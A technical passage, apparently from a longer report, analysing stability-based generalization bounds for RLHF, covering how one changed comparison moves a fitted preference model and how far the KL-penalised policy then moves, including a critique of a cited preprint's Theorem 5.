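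Their proof compares two runs, on S and S′, that share the same starting weights and random choices. Let G be the loss's Lipschitz constant, which here is the largest gradient norm for any single comparison, and let αₜ be the size of step t.

- With probability 1 − 1/n, both runs pick a comparison that the two samples share. If the loss is convex and smooth and the step is not too long, this step cannot push the two sets of weights further apart.
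- With probability 1/n, the runs pick the position where the samples differ. Each run moves its weights by at most αₜG, so the distance between them grows by at most 2αₜG.

Adding up the steps, the average distance between the final weights is at most (2G/n)·Σαₜ. For the linear Bradley-Terry model without a penalty, G is 2B and "not too long" means αₜ ≤ 2/B². The same conversion from weights to probabilities as before gives

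ζ ≤ 2B²·Σαₜ/n.

The sum of the step sizes replaces 1/λ in the earlier bound. One pass through the data with every step equal to 1/√n gives a sum of √n, so ζ is at most 2B²/√n. At B = 1 and n = 10,000 this bound is 0.02, the same as with a penalty of λ = 1/√n. A second pass with the same steps doubles the bound. To get the 1/n rate, a developer would have to keep the sum fixed as the data grew. But the weights can move at most G·Σαₜ from where they started, and that distance would also stay fixed, so the extra data would not allow a closer fit.

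The bound applies to an average over the random choices. But if the developer shuffles the comparisons and goes through them once with steps of equal size, the bound holds for every order, because the replaced comparison comes up exactly once.

With the quadratic penalty restored, the bound no longer depends on the length of training. Hardt and colleagues prove that with constant steps of moderate size, the average distance stays below 2G/(λn), provided each step projects the weights back into a ball that contains the minimiser. G must now include the gradient of the penalty. In the example with B = 1, λ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the bound is about 0.0047, close to the 0.004 for the exact minimiser.

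Training all the layers of a neural network makes the loss non-convex. Two runs can move apart even on steps where they use the same comparison, because their gradients may point away from each other. If s is the smoothness of the loss, the greatest rate at which its gradient changes, one shared step can multiply the distance between the runs by up to 1 + αₜs. If all steps are the same size, the distance can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

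Hardt and colleagues control it with two observations. The two runs are identical until the replaced comparison first comes up, and the chance that this has happened by step t₀ is at most t₀/n. If the step sizes also shrink as c/t, the steps after t₀ are too small to separate the runs by much. Balancing the two effects gives a stability bound after T steps that is proportional to

T^(sc/(sc + 1))/n.

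For a single pass, T = n and the bound falls as n^(−1/(sc + 1)), so the rate depends on the product of the smoothness s and the step constant c.

| Product sc | Rate for one pass | Value at n = 10,000, without constants |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | n^(−0.91) | 0.0002 |
| 0.5 | n^(−0.67) | 0.002 |
| 1 | n^(−0.5) | 0.01 |
| 3 | n^(−0.25) | 0.10 |
| 9 | n^(−0.1) | 0.40 |

Practical learning-rate schedules don't fit this theorem well. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on a language model, describes training a Bradley-Terry reward model for one pass through the data with a cosine schedule. This schedule stays near its peak for a good part of the run instead of falling as 1/t.

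A constant step size α satisfies αₜ ≤ c/t only if c is at least αT. Even with αs = 0.001, which is 2,000 times smaller than the limit in the convex case, one pass over 10,000 comparisons gives sc = 10 and a bound of 0.43 before constants. With 100,000 comparisons the bound rises to 0.89, so the guarantee gets worse as the data grows. The theorem also needs a loss between 0 and 1, but the log loss is unbounded unless something caps the scores.

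Some common training techniques improve the bounds. Hardt and colleagues show that weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, reduces s by the decay rate wherever s appears. Gradient clipping caps G directly, and averaging the weights over the whole run halves the convex bound. Their theorems cover plain gradient steps, but most developers use variants that carry over part of the previous step. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) analyzes these variants.

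### The claimed 1/√n rate for deep models

Horwitz and colleagues, citing Hardt and colleagues, state that deep preference models trained by stochastic gradient methods typically attain only ζ of order 1/√n. The McDiarmid bound gives nothing useful at that rate, so they use the newer concentration results.

The cited paper does not establish that deep models typically get a 1/√n rate from one pass. Its non-convex theorem gives that rate only when sc = 1, and there is no reason to think that value is typical. The closest statement in its introduction is that a quadratic penalty can bring an exponent in the non-convex result close to 1/2 without making the problem convex. A developer could add such a penalty, but this doesn't show how deep models usually behave.

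The theorem also gives an upper bound on instability, so a deep model could be much more stable than the bound, and "attain only" does not follow. "Attain" does not follow either, because the model could be much less stable if the training schedule violates the theorem's conditions.

In an appendix, Horwitz and colleagues give a different reason. They expect ζ to be of order 1/n for a "stable risk minimizer" and of order 1/√n "under concentration alone". The 1/√n rate presumably rests on a triangle inequality. If the models fitted to S and S′ are each within ε of the best possible model, they are within 2ε of each other, and statistical errors of this kind usually shrink as 1/√n.

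This argument shows that the two models are close with high probability, while ζ is a worst case over all datasets, and the bound from the argument can be larger or smaller than ζ. Suppose 10,000 people from an evenly split population vote on one pair of responses, and the model predicts the observed frequency. With 95% probability the prediction is within 0.0098 of 1/2, so two predictions within that range differ by at most 0.0196. Replacing one vote moves the prediction by at most 0.0001, which is about 200 times smaller.

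In the example of Zhu and colleagues, the fitted model is close to the truth on average, yet ζ is still 1. The rare pair makes up a share 1/n of the data, so even a completely wrong prediction for it adds at most 1/n to the average error in predicted probability. The common pair contributes an error of order 1/√n. Capping ζ through concentration would require the error to be small for every pair of responses at once and on every dataset, but concentration results do not cover the unlucky datasets.

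A cap on how far one comparison can move the preference model is still useful if it holds only for most datasets. For a loss between 0 and 1, the exceptional datasets add at most their own probability to the expected generalization gap. But the high-probability bound that Horwitz and colleagues rely on assumes that the cap holds for every dataset.

The 1/n rate has been proved for a linear model with a fixed penalty, and the 1/√n rate for a convex loss and a single pass with steps of 1/√n. For a deep preference model trained in the ordinary way, 1/√n is an assumption. *Learning Rates for Nonconvex Pairwise Learning* (2021) notes that stability analyses of learning from pairs generally require convexity, and it uses uniform convergence instead for non-convex problems.

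### Preference models that memorise their labels

One kind of deep model certainly does not reach 1/√n. Suppose a procedure always fits its sample so closely that the winner of every training comparison gets a predicted probability of at least 1 − ε. As with the learner that stores every comparison, the test is to flip one label. For a pair that appears once in the sample, the predicted probability of the original winner falls from at least 1 − ε to at most ε. Therefore

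ζ ≥ 1 − 2ε.

With ε = 0.01, ζ is at least 0.98 for every n.

The argument requires the procedure to fit the flipped label as well as the original one. If all the labels followed a simple rule, a procedure could fit them perfectly and still fail to fit one flipped label that broke the rule. But preference labels are noisier because annotators disagree, so a model that reproduces every recorded label also reproduces some that a second annotator would have reversed.

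Partial memorisation gives a weaker version of the same result. Suppose a developer replaces the label of one comparison with a coin toss. Let p₁ be the predicted probability that y beats y′ when the coin makes y the winner, and p₀ the same probability when it makes y′ the winner. The average probability that the model gives to the recorded label is

½·p₁ + ½·(1 − p₀) = ½ + ½·(p₁ − p₀).

A model that learned nothing from the toss would average 1/2. If the average is 0.7, the prediction moves by 0.4 on average when the label flips, so ζ is at least 0.4. A developer could estimate this average by randomising a few hundred labels and training once, without retraining on neighbouring datasets.

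Most published evidence on how closely reward models fit their labels is indirect. *Command A* reports that reward models tend to memorise heavily and that their performance collapses in a second epoch. Zhu and colleagues trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on a public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, with labels drawn from the predictions of a larger reward model. Under ordinary maximum likelihood, the test loss began to rise after one to two epochs. They also cite the paper on InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, for the observation that a reward model's test loss can rise after the first epoch.

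*A Long Way to Go* (2023) reports some contrary evidence. It repeats the usual advice to train for one epoch, but in one analysis its own reward models were trained for five epochs without a significant fall in accuracy on held-out comparisons. The two findings are compatible because accuracy records only which response has the higher score, whereas log loss also rises when the model becomes too confident in its mistakes. Log loss is more relevant here because ζ concerns predicted probabilities, but neither metric measures ζ, since a model can overfit badly on average while each single label has a modest effect.

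Softer labels do not solve the problem, although they look as if they might. *Command A* uses a target of 0.999 instead of 1 for its most trusted comparisons and 0.5 for ties. A pair with one such comparison then has a finite best-fitting score difference, about 6.9. But if the winner changes, the fitted probability goes from 0.999 to 0.001, so a model that fits these targets exactly still has ζ of at least 0.998. What limits ζ is a failure to fit single labels exactly, and training for only one epoch is a crude way to ensure that. (Measurements on real models come later.)

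### What counts as one record

So far one record has been one comparison. Datasets often have a larger natural unit, and replacing that unit moves the preference model further.

InstructGPT's annotators ranked several responses to each prompt. A ranking of M responses contains M(M − 1)/2 comparisons, so a ranking of nine contains 36. In the general model of Zhu and colleagues, one sample likewise consists of a prompt, M responses and a ranking. Replacing a whole ranking of nine is equivalent to replacing its 36 comparisons one at a time, so the prediction moves by at most 36ζ. In the penalised example with 10,000 comparisons, this raises the bound from 0.002 to 0.072.

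Putting the number of prompts, about 278, into the formula gives the same figure, 2B²/(λ·278) = 0.072. Splitting rankings into comparisons makes the dataset look 36 times larger without improving the guarantee for a new prompt.

The effect is bigger if one response appears in many comparisons. *Graph-based Generalization Bounds for Learning Binary Relations* (2013) derives a bound for training examples that are labelled pairs of items. In its argument, removing one pair along with the k other pairs that share an item with it takes k + 1 examples out of the training data, and the loss on any prediction changes by at most k + 1 times the cap for a single example.

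A separate theory covers data in which the items are the independent records and the learner forms all the pairs itself. Agarwal and Niyogi (2009) developed the stability approach for ranking, and later work extended it to pairwise learning in general, including learning a measure of similarity between items. *Simple Stochastic and Online Gradient Descent Algorithms for Pairwise Learning* (2021) defines stability by how far the fitted weights move when one item changes, the same quantity that the linear derivation bounds first. Multiplying this distance by the loss's Lipschitz constant bounds the change in loss, as before.

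In pairwise learning, the bound on the expected generalization gap doubles to twice the uniform stability, because a test loss involves two fresh items and the exchange argument has to swap them in one at a time. The stability is also weaker for the same number of comparisons. Among 142 responses there are 10,011 possible pairs, and replacing one response changes 141 of them. The cap on how far the penalised model's predictions can move is then 0.28, compared with 0.002 when a single comparison is replaced.

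This theory fits a project that collects a pool of responses and compares all of them with each other. In the more common design, each prompt has its own few responses, so the prompts are the independent records and the ordinary theory applies instead, with the prompt as the unit.

Stability can also be measured by replacing one annotator instead of one comparison. If 40 people label 250 comparisons each, replacing one person's comparisons and labels could move a prediction by up to 0.5 under the same penalty, which is close to no guarantee. This bound is pessimistic because most annotators would agree on most comparisons, but a worst-case bound has to allow for one who disagrees on everything.

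The right unit depends on what the guarantee should cover, because the exchange argument requires independent records and a fresh record drawn in the same way. If new comparisons will come from the same 40 people on new prompts, the unit can be the prompt. If they will come from people outside the group, and tastes differ from person to person, the annotators are the independent draws, so n is 40 no matter how many comparisons they have labelled.

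## Sensitivity of the policy-optimisation map: how far a changed preference model moves the policy

The policy-optimisation map takes a preference model and returns a policy, so the comparisons affect the policy only through the preference model fitted to them. The map's sensitivity K is the furthest the policy can move, in total variation distance, per unit of change in the preference model after a refit. Only some common ways of optimising a policy have a finite K.

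### A changed score

The penalised solution is the policy π ∝ π_ref·exp(r/β). If refitting the preference model changes each response's score from r to r + h, the new policy is π′ ∝ π·exp(h/β), because both policies use the same reference π_ref. Only score differences between responses to the same prompt affect the policy, so we measure the size of the change by s, the largest value of h minus the smallest over all responses to a prompt.

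1. Let E be the set of responses whose probability rises. The total variation distance is then π′(E) − π(E).
2. Moving from π to π′ multiplies each response's probability by exp(h/β) and rescales the total to 1. For any two responses these factors have a ratio of at most exp(s/β). The odds of E, meaning its probability divided by the probability of everything else, therefore grow by a factor of at most exp(s/β).
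3. When the log-odds of E rise by t, its probability goes from σ(a) to σ(a + t) for some a. This rise is largest when the two ends lie symmetrically around 1/2, where it equals tanh(t/4). The function tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is close to its argument for small values and never exceeds 1.

Setting t = s/β gives

TV(π, π′) ≤ tanh(s/(4β)).

In the ten-annotator example, one changed vote moved the score difference by 0.405. The policy moved by 0.1 at β = 1, where the bound is 0.101, and by 0.483 at β = 0.1, where the bound is 0.767. No smaller bound would be correct for every reference policy. If the reference had given A a probability of 0.116 instead of 1/2, the same vote at β = 0.1 would have moved the policy from 0.884 to 0.116, a change equal to the bound of 0.767.

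Since tanh(x) is at most x for positive x, K is at most 1/(4β) per unit of score difference.

The KL divergence has a similar bound. Writing out the definition gives

KL(π‖π′) = log E_π[exp(h/β)] − E_π[h/β].

By Hoeffding's lemma, log E[exp(X)] − E[X] is at most w²/8 for any quantity X whose values span a range of width w. Here w is s/β, so KL(π‖π′) ≤ s²/(8β²). The same argument works with the two policies exchanged, so the bound also holds for KL(π′‖π).

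Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, also treat reward modelling and policy optimisation as separate stages. They prove that if the learned score differences converge to the true ones as the data grow, the policy from entropy-regularised training converges too. Their theorem gives no rate for the second stage, but the tanh bound does, because it applies to any two sets of scores, including the learned and true ones.

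### Where the change falls

The number s is a worst case over all responses, including ones that the policy would never produce. An exact formula shows which changes matter. Let πₜ ∝ π·exp(t·h/β) for t between 0 and 1, a path of policies that starts at π and ends at π′. Then

KL(π‖π′) = (1/β²)·∫₀¹ (1 − t)·Var_πₜ(h) dt,

where Var_πₜ(h) is the variance of the score change over responses drawn from πₜ. To derive it, let A(t) = log E_π[exp(t·h/β)]. Its first derivative is the mean of h/β under πₜ, and its second derivative is the variance of h/β. The divergence equals A(1) − A(0) − A′(0), which Taylor's formula turns into the integral. A variable with range s has variance at most s²/4, and substituting this gives s²/(8β²) again.

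Suppose the score changes span 0.008, but their standard deviation is only 0.001 under every policy on the path. At β = 0.1, the KL divergence is then at most 0.00005, compared with the bound of 0.0008 from the span alone. By Pinsker's inequality, the policy moves by at most 0.005 in total variation instead of 0.02. A refit that changes the scores of gibberish therefore has almost no effect on the policy if no policy on the path produces gibberish.

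The formula must be evaluated along the whole path, because the variance of the score change under the old policy alone can mislead. Suppose the old policy gives some response a probability of one in a million, and the refit changes only that response's score. A change of 2 in either direction has the same variance under the old policy, about 0.000004. If the score falls by 2, at most a millionth of the probability moves. If it rises by 2 at β = 0.1, the response's odds grow by a factor of e²⁰, about 485 million, and the new policy gives it a probability of 0.998.

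A small s prevents a rare response from becoming common. At s = 0.008 and β = 0.1, a response's odds can grow by at most about 8%, so a one-in-a-million response stays at about one in a million. At β = 0.01, the odds can grow by a factor of at most about 2.2. For rare responses, this limit is much tighter than a total variation bound, which would allow a response to go from one in a million to one in fifty.

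### What β buys and what it costs

In the penalised linear model with 10,000 comparisons, replacing one comparison moved any score difference by at most 0.008. The table shows how far that change can move the policy. Its last column shows the most reward that the penalised policy can give up for this stability, compared with always choosing the best response, if the reference policy gives that response a probability of one in a million.

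| β | Total variation, at most | KL divergence, at most | Reward given up, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.000008 | 13.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.0008 | 1.38 |
| 0.01 | 0.197 | 0.08 | 0.138 |
| 0.001 | 0.964 | 8 | 0.0138 |

The last column comes from comparing the penalised optimum with a policy that always gives the best response y*. That policy scores r(y*) − β·log(1/π_ref(y*)) on the penalised objective, so the optimum scores at least that much. The optimum's average reward is at least its score, because the penalty is never negative. It therefore sacrifices at most β·log(1/π_ref(y*)) in reward. Dividing β by ten divides this limit by ten and multiplies K by ten.

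These figures measure the change in the model by score differences, while fitting stability ζ uses predicted probabilities, and one cannot always be converted into the other. Suppose β = 1 and the reference gives response A a probability of 0.3%. If the predicted probability that A beats B falls from 0.999 to 0.99, the policy's probability of A falls from 0.75 to 0.23. The preference model changes by 0.009 and the policy by 0.52, and the ratio of the policy change to the preference change can be made arbitrarily large by starting closer to 1. In units of predicted probability, the score-based map therefore has no finite K unless the scores are bounded. If no score difference exceeds 3 in size, K is at most about 5.5/β.

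A developer can also undo some of the stability after training by sampling from the model at a temperature T below 1. Sampling at temperature T raises the probability of each next token to the power 1/T and then rescales. For one-token answers, this has the same effect on K as replacing β with βT, so sampling at T = 0.5 doubles K. Always choosing the most probable answer corresponds to T = 0. If there are two possible answers, a shift in the trained policy's probability for one of them from 0.505 to 0.495 then changes which answer the user sees.

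### Near-ties and the policy cliff

Without a penalty, a slight shift in preferences can switch the policy from always A to always B, as in the example with three groups of annotators. The policy then moves by 1 in total variation however small the shift, so no finite K exists.

Xu (2025) proves a general version in *The Policy Cliff* for text generated token by token. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the optimal value of an action is the total discounted reward from taking it and then continuing optimally. These values are stable. If every reward changes by at most ε, they change by at most ε divided by one minus the discount factor (the weight on each later step's reward relative to the one before). The set of best actions is less stable. Where m actions tie, Xu raises the value of one of them by an arbitrarily small amount, then works backwards to find a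 reward function, arbitrarily close to the original, that produces the new values. A policy that had spread its probability evenly over the m tied actions now puts all of it on one, so a fraction (m − 1)/m of its probability moves, which is 1/2 for two actions and 0.9 for ten.

Xu argues that such ties are common in language generation because many phrasings are equally good, and a reward based only on correctness scores every response that reaches the right answer the same. A small bonus for a format or a small penalty on length then breaks the tie and abruptly changes the model's style. Xu presents this as a common explanation for sudden shifts in style, ignored instructions and reasoning that doesn't support the answer.

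The greedy policy can jump when two responses tie, but a neural network that outputs real numbers will rarely score two different responses exactly equally. If the top response leads by more than s, no change of size s affects the choice. Xu has a matching theorem that the map is continuous wherever the best action stays unique. How much a refit matters in practice therefore depends on how many prompts have their two best responses within s of each other. If 3% of prompts do, at most 3% of the greedy answers can change, even though the worst-case K is infinite.

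The cliff also arises when there is no penalty. Xu proves that an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability, removes the cliff. If every reward changes by at most ε, the policy moves by at most ε/(2α) divided by one minus the discount factor, where α is the weight of the bonus. With a single choice and no future rewards, this agrees with the bound above, because changes of up to ε in either direction alter score differences by up to 2ε. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is a hundred times larger because changed rewards can accumulate over many tokens. Giving the whole response one score avoids this factor, and s then measures the change in that score regardless of the response's length.

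Xu proves the smoothness result for the entropy bonus, and describes the KL penalty as a tie-breaker that favours responses close to the base model. The three-step proof above covers the KL penalty directly. The penalty makes the policy change continuously with the scores instead of jumping, but the change is rapid when β is small. At β = 0.01, a change of 0.04 in a score difference can still move the policy by 0.76, so a developer who sees an abrupt change in behaviour could be seeing either a discontinuous jump or a rapid continuous change.

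Many developers combine several reward models, such as one for mathematics and another for safety. Xu models this as a weighted average whose weights may depend on the prompt. A change to one reward model then moves the combined score by its weight times the change, so a model with a weight of 0.2 has a fifth of the influence on the policy. This holds only if the weights stay fixed when the reward model changes, so the bound does not apply if they depend on the rewards.

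### Best-of-N and limits on divergence

Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest score. It needs no training, and the resulting policy stays close to the reference because no response becomes more than N times as likely. However, no finite K bounds how far the policy moves relative to a change in the preference model.

Suppose the reference policy gives A and B probability 1/2 each and N = 4. If A scores slightly higher, best-of-4 returns A unless all four draws are B, so A has probability 1 − 1/16 = 0.9375. If B scores slightly higher, A has probability 0.0625. Any change in scores that reverses the order, however small, therefore moves the policy by 0.875. This is the most that best-of-4 can move. Under any ranking, a set of responses with reference probability p ends up with probability between p⁴ and 1 − (1 − p)⁴, and the gap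 between these bounds is largest at p = 1/2, where it equals 0.875.

With thousands of possible responses, swapping two neighbours in the ranking barely changes the policy, because the four draws will rarely include both. If the two responses each have probability 0.001, the swap moves the policy by about 0.00001 at most. But one refit can reorder many responses at once, and reversing the order of a large group of nearly tied responses moves the policy by 0.875 again.

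The penalised policy is stable because each further step away from the reference must be justified by a gain in reward, so a tiny lead justifies only a tiny departure. A hard limit on distance from the reference does not give the same stability. Suppose a developer maximises reward subject to a KL divergence of at most 0.459 from the even reference. Any lead, however small, then moves the policy all the way to the limit, where the better response has a probability of 0.9375. At a near-tie, a small change in reward can reverse the lead, which also shifts each response's probability by 0.875. Software that adjusts β during training to hit a target divergence behaves more like the limit, because it uses a smaller β when the lead is smaller.

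### Preference matrices and Theorem 5

When the preference model is a matrix P of win probabilities, the policy is the equilibrium that solves log π = log π_ref + Pπ/β + constant. Changing P changes each response's win probability against a given opponent, and it also changes the opponent, because the opponent is the policy itself.

Horwitz and colleagues address this in their Theorem 5. They allow for risk-adjusted preferences, in which a response's average win probability gives way to a measure that puts more weight on the opponents it does badly against. One such measure is conditional value at risk, the average over the worst share α of outcomes. The vector Pπ then becomes a nonlinear function of π. Let J be the matrix of its derivatives, and let λ̄ be the largest value of ξᵀJξ over all policies and all vectors ξ that have length 1 and entries summing to zero. The theorem uses the modulus

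μ = β − 2λ̄

and requires it to be positive. It then states that when P changes to P′, the logits θ (the log-probabilities, up to a constant) move by at most

‖θ − θ′‖ ≤ ‖(P − P′)π′‖ / μ,

where P and P′ stand for the risk-adjusted versions, ‖·‖ is Euclidean length and μ is the smaller of the two moduli. For the plain average, J is P itself and λ̄ is zero, so μ = β.

The proof of Theorem 5 has a gap in the version dated May 14, 2026. It relies on strong monotonicity of the equilibrium equation's residual, F(θ) = β(θ − θ_ref) − Pπ. This requires the inner product of the change in F with the change in the logits, θ₁ − θ₂, to be at least μ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖². The main text instead examines the inner product of the change in F with the change in the policy, π₁ − π₂, and the proof treats the logit bound as the Euclidean form of the same fact.

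P is half the all-ones matrix plus a skew-symmetric matrix A, meaning Aᵀ = −A. Since δᵀAδ = 0 for any vector δ, A cancels when the change in policy appears on both sides of the product. When the change in logits appears on one side instead, the product contains (θ₁ − θ₂)ᵀA(π₁ − π₂), which need not vanish because the changes in logits and policy generally point in different directions.

An example worked out here shows that the theorem itself can fail without any risk adjustment. Of three responses, A and B are evenly matched, while C always beats A and loses to B. The reference policy gives C a probability of one in a million and splits the rest between A and B. The probability that A beats B then rises from 0.50 to 0.51, with β = 0.1.

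- The policy shifts slightly towards A, from 0.5 to 0.525.
- C's win probability against this policy rises from 0.5 to 0.525 as well, because C beats A.
- Dividing by β raises C's logit by 0.25.
- Taking all three responses together, the logits move by 0.22, while Theorem 5 caps the movement at 0.071.

C remains about as rare as before, so the failure hardly affects what the policy does. But it shows that logits are the wrong thing to measure, since a response's logit can change a lot even when the response almost never appears.

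Using the theorem to bound the policy raises another problem. The vector (P − P′)π′ has one entry per response, and if each entry is as large as ζ, its Euclidean length is ζ·√|Y|, where |Y| is the number of possible responses. Horwitz and colleagues omit the factor √|Y| when deriving one of their bounds on the KL divergence, but include it in their theorem on the generalization gap. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, so the factor is about 10²³⁵.

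### A direct argument for the equilibrium

Working with policy differences throughout avoids both problems. The following argument was derived for this report, not taken from the preprint, and covers the ordinary game without risk adjustment. Let π and π′ be the equilibria for P and P′, let δ = π − π′, and suppose no win probability changes by more than ζ.

1. Subtract one equilibrium equation from the other: log π − log π′ = (Pπ − P′π′)/β + constant.
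2. Multiply each entry by the matching entry of δ and add them up. The constant disappears because δ sums to zero. The left side becomes KL(π‖π′) + KL(π′‖π).
3. Split Pπ − P′π′ into Pδ + (P − P′)π′. The first part contributes δᵀPδ, which is zero. The skew part of P cancels as above, and the all-ones part vanishes because δ sums to zero.
4. Each entry of (P − P′)π′ is an average of changes in win probability, so it is at most ζ in size. The absolute values of the entries of δ add up to 2·TV. The sum of the two divergences is therefore at most 2ζ·TV/β.
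5. By Pinsker's inequality each divergence is at least 2·TV², so 4·TV² ≤ 2ζ·TV/β.

Dividing by 4·TV gives

TV(π, π′) ≤ ζ/(2β).

So K is at most 1/(2β) per unit of predicted probability, regardless of the number of responses. Unlike the bound for the score-based map, this bound requires no limit on the preference model's confidence, because win probabilities enter the equation directly and cannot exceed 1.

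In the three-response example, the bound is 0.05 and the policy moved by 0.025. With the ten annotators, where ζ was 0.1, the bound is 0.05 at β = 1 and 0.5 at β = 0.1, about twice the actual movements of 0.025 and 0.231. Substituting the result into step 4 shows that the two divergences sum to at most ζ²/β². This recovers the bound on the KL divergence that Horwitz and colleagues state in their Proposition 2, at least for the plain average.

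The argument extends to risk-adjusted preferences if the adjustment is smooth enough to have a λ̄. Let ζ now cap the change in every risk-adjusted win probability, whatever the opponent's policy. In step 3, the first part no longer vanishes, but it is at most λ̄ times the squared length of δ, and that squared length is at most 2·TV². Carrying the extra term through gives

TV(π, π′) ≤ ζ/(2β − λ̄), for λ̄ between 0 and 2β.

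This requirement is weaker than μ > 0, which needs λ̄ below β/2, but it still doesn't cover strong risk adjustments. Horwitz and colleagues bound λ̄ for conditional value at risk by Δ²(1 − α)/α, where Δ is the widest range of win probabilities that any one response has against the others. If some response always beats one opponent and always loses to another, Δ is 1. At β = 0.1, their condition then requires α of at least 0.95, and the weaker one requires α above 0.83. Their experiments use α = 0.25 and 0.125. With Δ = 1, even α = 0.25 would need β above 1.5 under the weaker condition. The trained policies could still be stable, since λ̄ may be smaller than its bound, but these theorems don't prove it.

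### When optimisation stops early or misses the optimum

Everything so far compares exact solutions, and a training run produces only an approximation. Suppose it returns a policy q whose penalised objective falls short of the best possible value by g. By the identity behind the exact solution, this shortfall equals β·KL(q‖π_r), so Pinsker's inequality puts q within √(g/(2β)) of the optimum. Two runs on neighbouring preference models can each be off by that much, which gives

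TV(q, q′) ≤ tanh(s/(4β)) + √(2g/β).

At β = 0.1 and s = 0.008, the first term is 0.02. A shortfall g of only 0.001 makes the second term 0.14. The second term is no larger than the first only if the shortfall is below about 0.00002, which is hard even to measure from sampled responses. More comparisons reduce s but not g. The sum is pessimistic, since two runs with the same random choices may miss their optima in the same direction, but proving that requires an analysis of the training algorithm.

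For the game, Horwitz and colleagues bound the error that remains when extragradient, a method that takes a trial step before each real one, is stopped early. Each step multiplies the initial squared error by 1 − ημ, where η is the step size, until the error reaches a floor due to sampling noise and, for some risk measures, biased estimates. With η = 0.1, cutting the initial squared error a thousandfold takes about 690 steps at μ = 0.1 and 6,900 at μ = 0.01. A small β therefore makes the exact solution both more sensitive and slower to reach. The convergence proofs in the appendix also take products with logit differences, so the doubt about Theorem 5 applies to these rates too.

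Stopping early on purpose can help. Consider an idealised algorithm that starts at the reference, stores a separate probability for every response, and at each step multiplies these probabilities by exp(η·(r − β·log(π/π_ref))) before rescaling. Its policy after t steps is exactly the penalised solution for a larger KL strength,

βₜ = β/(1 − (1 − ηβ)ᵗ).

With β = 0.01 and η = 0.1, the policy after 100 steps is the same as the policy at convergence with β = 0.105, so at s = 0.008 it can move by at most 0.019 instead of 0.197. With no penalty at all, stopping after t steps is equivalent to a penalty of 1/(ηt), and the cliff appears only as t goes to infinity. Like a larger β, early stopping also reduces how far the policy follows the learned reward.

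A neural network does not store a separate probability for each response, so a small change in reward can still cause a large jump in the policy, even with a penalty. Suppose a network could represent only two policies for some prompt, one giving A a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. If the reference policy gives A a probability of 0.5, both incur the same penalty, so a tiny change in reward that reverses which response scores higher moves A's probability by 0.8. The cap of s/(4β) would still hold if any mixture of two available policies were also available, because the penalised objective curves downwards between any two of them. A network with a fixed set of weights may not be able to represent these mixtures. Its objective may also have several local optima, and two training runs with slightly different rewards may end up at different ones, just as two runs of stochastic gradient descent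 can drift apart when they fit the preference model.

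## The joined bound, premise by premise: why fitting stability sets the rate

Replacing one comparison moves every predicted preference probability by at most ζ, and that moves the policy by at most Kζ in total variation. To turn this into a statement about performance, let L be the most that the loss on any record can change per unit of total variation between two policies. The loss then changes by at most L·K·ζ for every sample, every replacement and every test record. That is the definition of uniform stability, so

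γₙ ≤ L·K·ζ,

and by the exchange argument the expected generalization gap is no larger than this product.

In the running example, the loss is the probability the policy gives to the rejected response. Between two policies, any response's probability changes by at most their total variation distance, so L is 1. In the preference game, K is 1/(2β), so γₙ ≤ ζ/(2β). The table applies this bound to the penalised linear preference model with B = 1, for which ζ is at most 2/(λn).

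| n | β | γₙ at most, λ = 0.1 throughout | γₙ at most, λ = 1/√n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

For any β, collecting 100 times as many comparisons divides the third column by 100 and the fourth by 10. Dividing β by 10 multiplies every entry by 10, regardless of dataset size. K depends on the penalty and L on the loss, but neither depends on n, so with β fixed, the bound shrinks with n at the same rate as ζ.

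For a policy trained on scores, the same argument applies in units of score difference, with K = 1/(4β). For the linear model, this gives γₙ ≤ 2B²/(βλn), and the bound is 0.02 at β = 0.1 and n = 10,000.

With K and L fixed, γₙ must fall at least as fast as ζ, and it can fall faster because the product is only an upper bound. For example, if a refit changes only the predictions about responses the policy almost never produces, ζ can be large while the policy barely changes.

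### Why the penalty cannot rescue an unstable preference model

The KL penalty does not secure a 1/n rate, even though it is a form of regularisation and regularisation usually makes a learner more stable. Horwitz and colleagues explain in an appendix that the penalty controls how the policy responds to a given preference model, while ζ describes how that preference model depends on the sample. They call the two stabilities "decoupled". In the two-step procedure, the developer finishes fitting the preference model before β has any effect.

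If a preference model memorises its labels, so that ζ is at least 0.98 however many comparisons it is trained on, the best available bound on γₙ at β = 1 is 0.49, whether n is 100 or 100 million. Lowering the bound to 0.01 would require β = 49. Since win probabilities differ by at most 1 between responses, the policy would then stay within tanh(1/(4·49)) ≈ 0.005 of the reference in total variation, and it would be stable because it had learned almost nothing from the annotators.

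A developer could also let β grow with the amount of data. If ζ falls as 1/√n and β grows as √n, then γₙ falls as 1/n. But the policy also converges to the reference model, so the faster rate has no value.

### When β shrinks as the data grows

With more comparisons, a developer has more reason to trust the preference model, so the more natural choice is to weaken the penalty and follow the model more closely. In that case, K grows with n, and the rate depends on both ζ and β.

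| β | γₙ if ζ is of order 1/n | γₙ if ζ is of order 1/√n |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1/n | 1/√n |
| Of order n^(−1/4) | n^(−3/4) | n^(−1/4) |
| Of order 1/√n | 1/√n | No decrease |

In the bottom right corner, the two effects cancel and extra data does not improve the bound at all.

How fast a developer should weaken the penalty depends on how much the penalty hurts the policy's performance. At equilibrium, the policy is a best reply to itself under the penalized objective. Comparing it with a policy that always gives some response y shows that, according to the preference model, y beats the policy with probability at most 1/2 + β·log(1/π_ref(y)). For a response with a reference probability of one in a million, the excess over 1/2 is at most 13.8β. A smaller β lowers this bound but raises the bound on the generalization gap, ζ/(2β).

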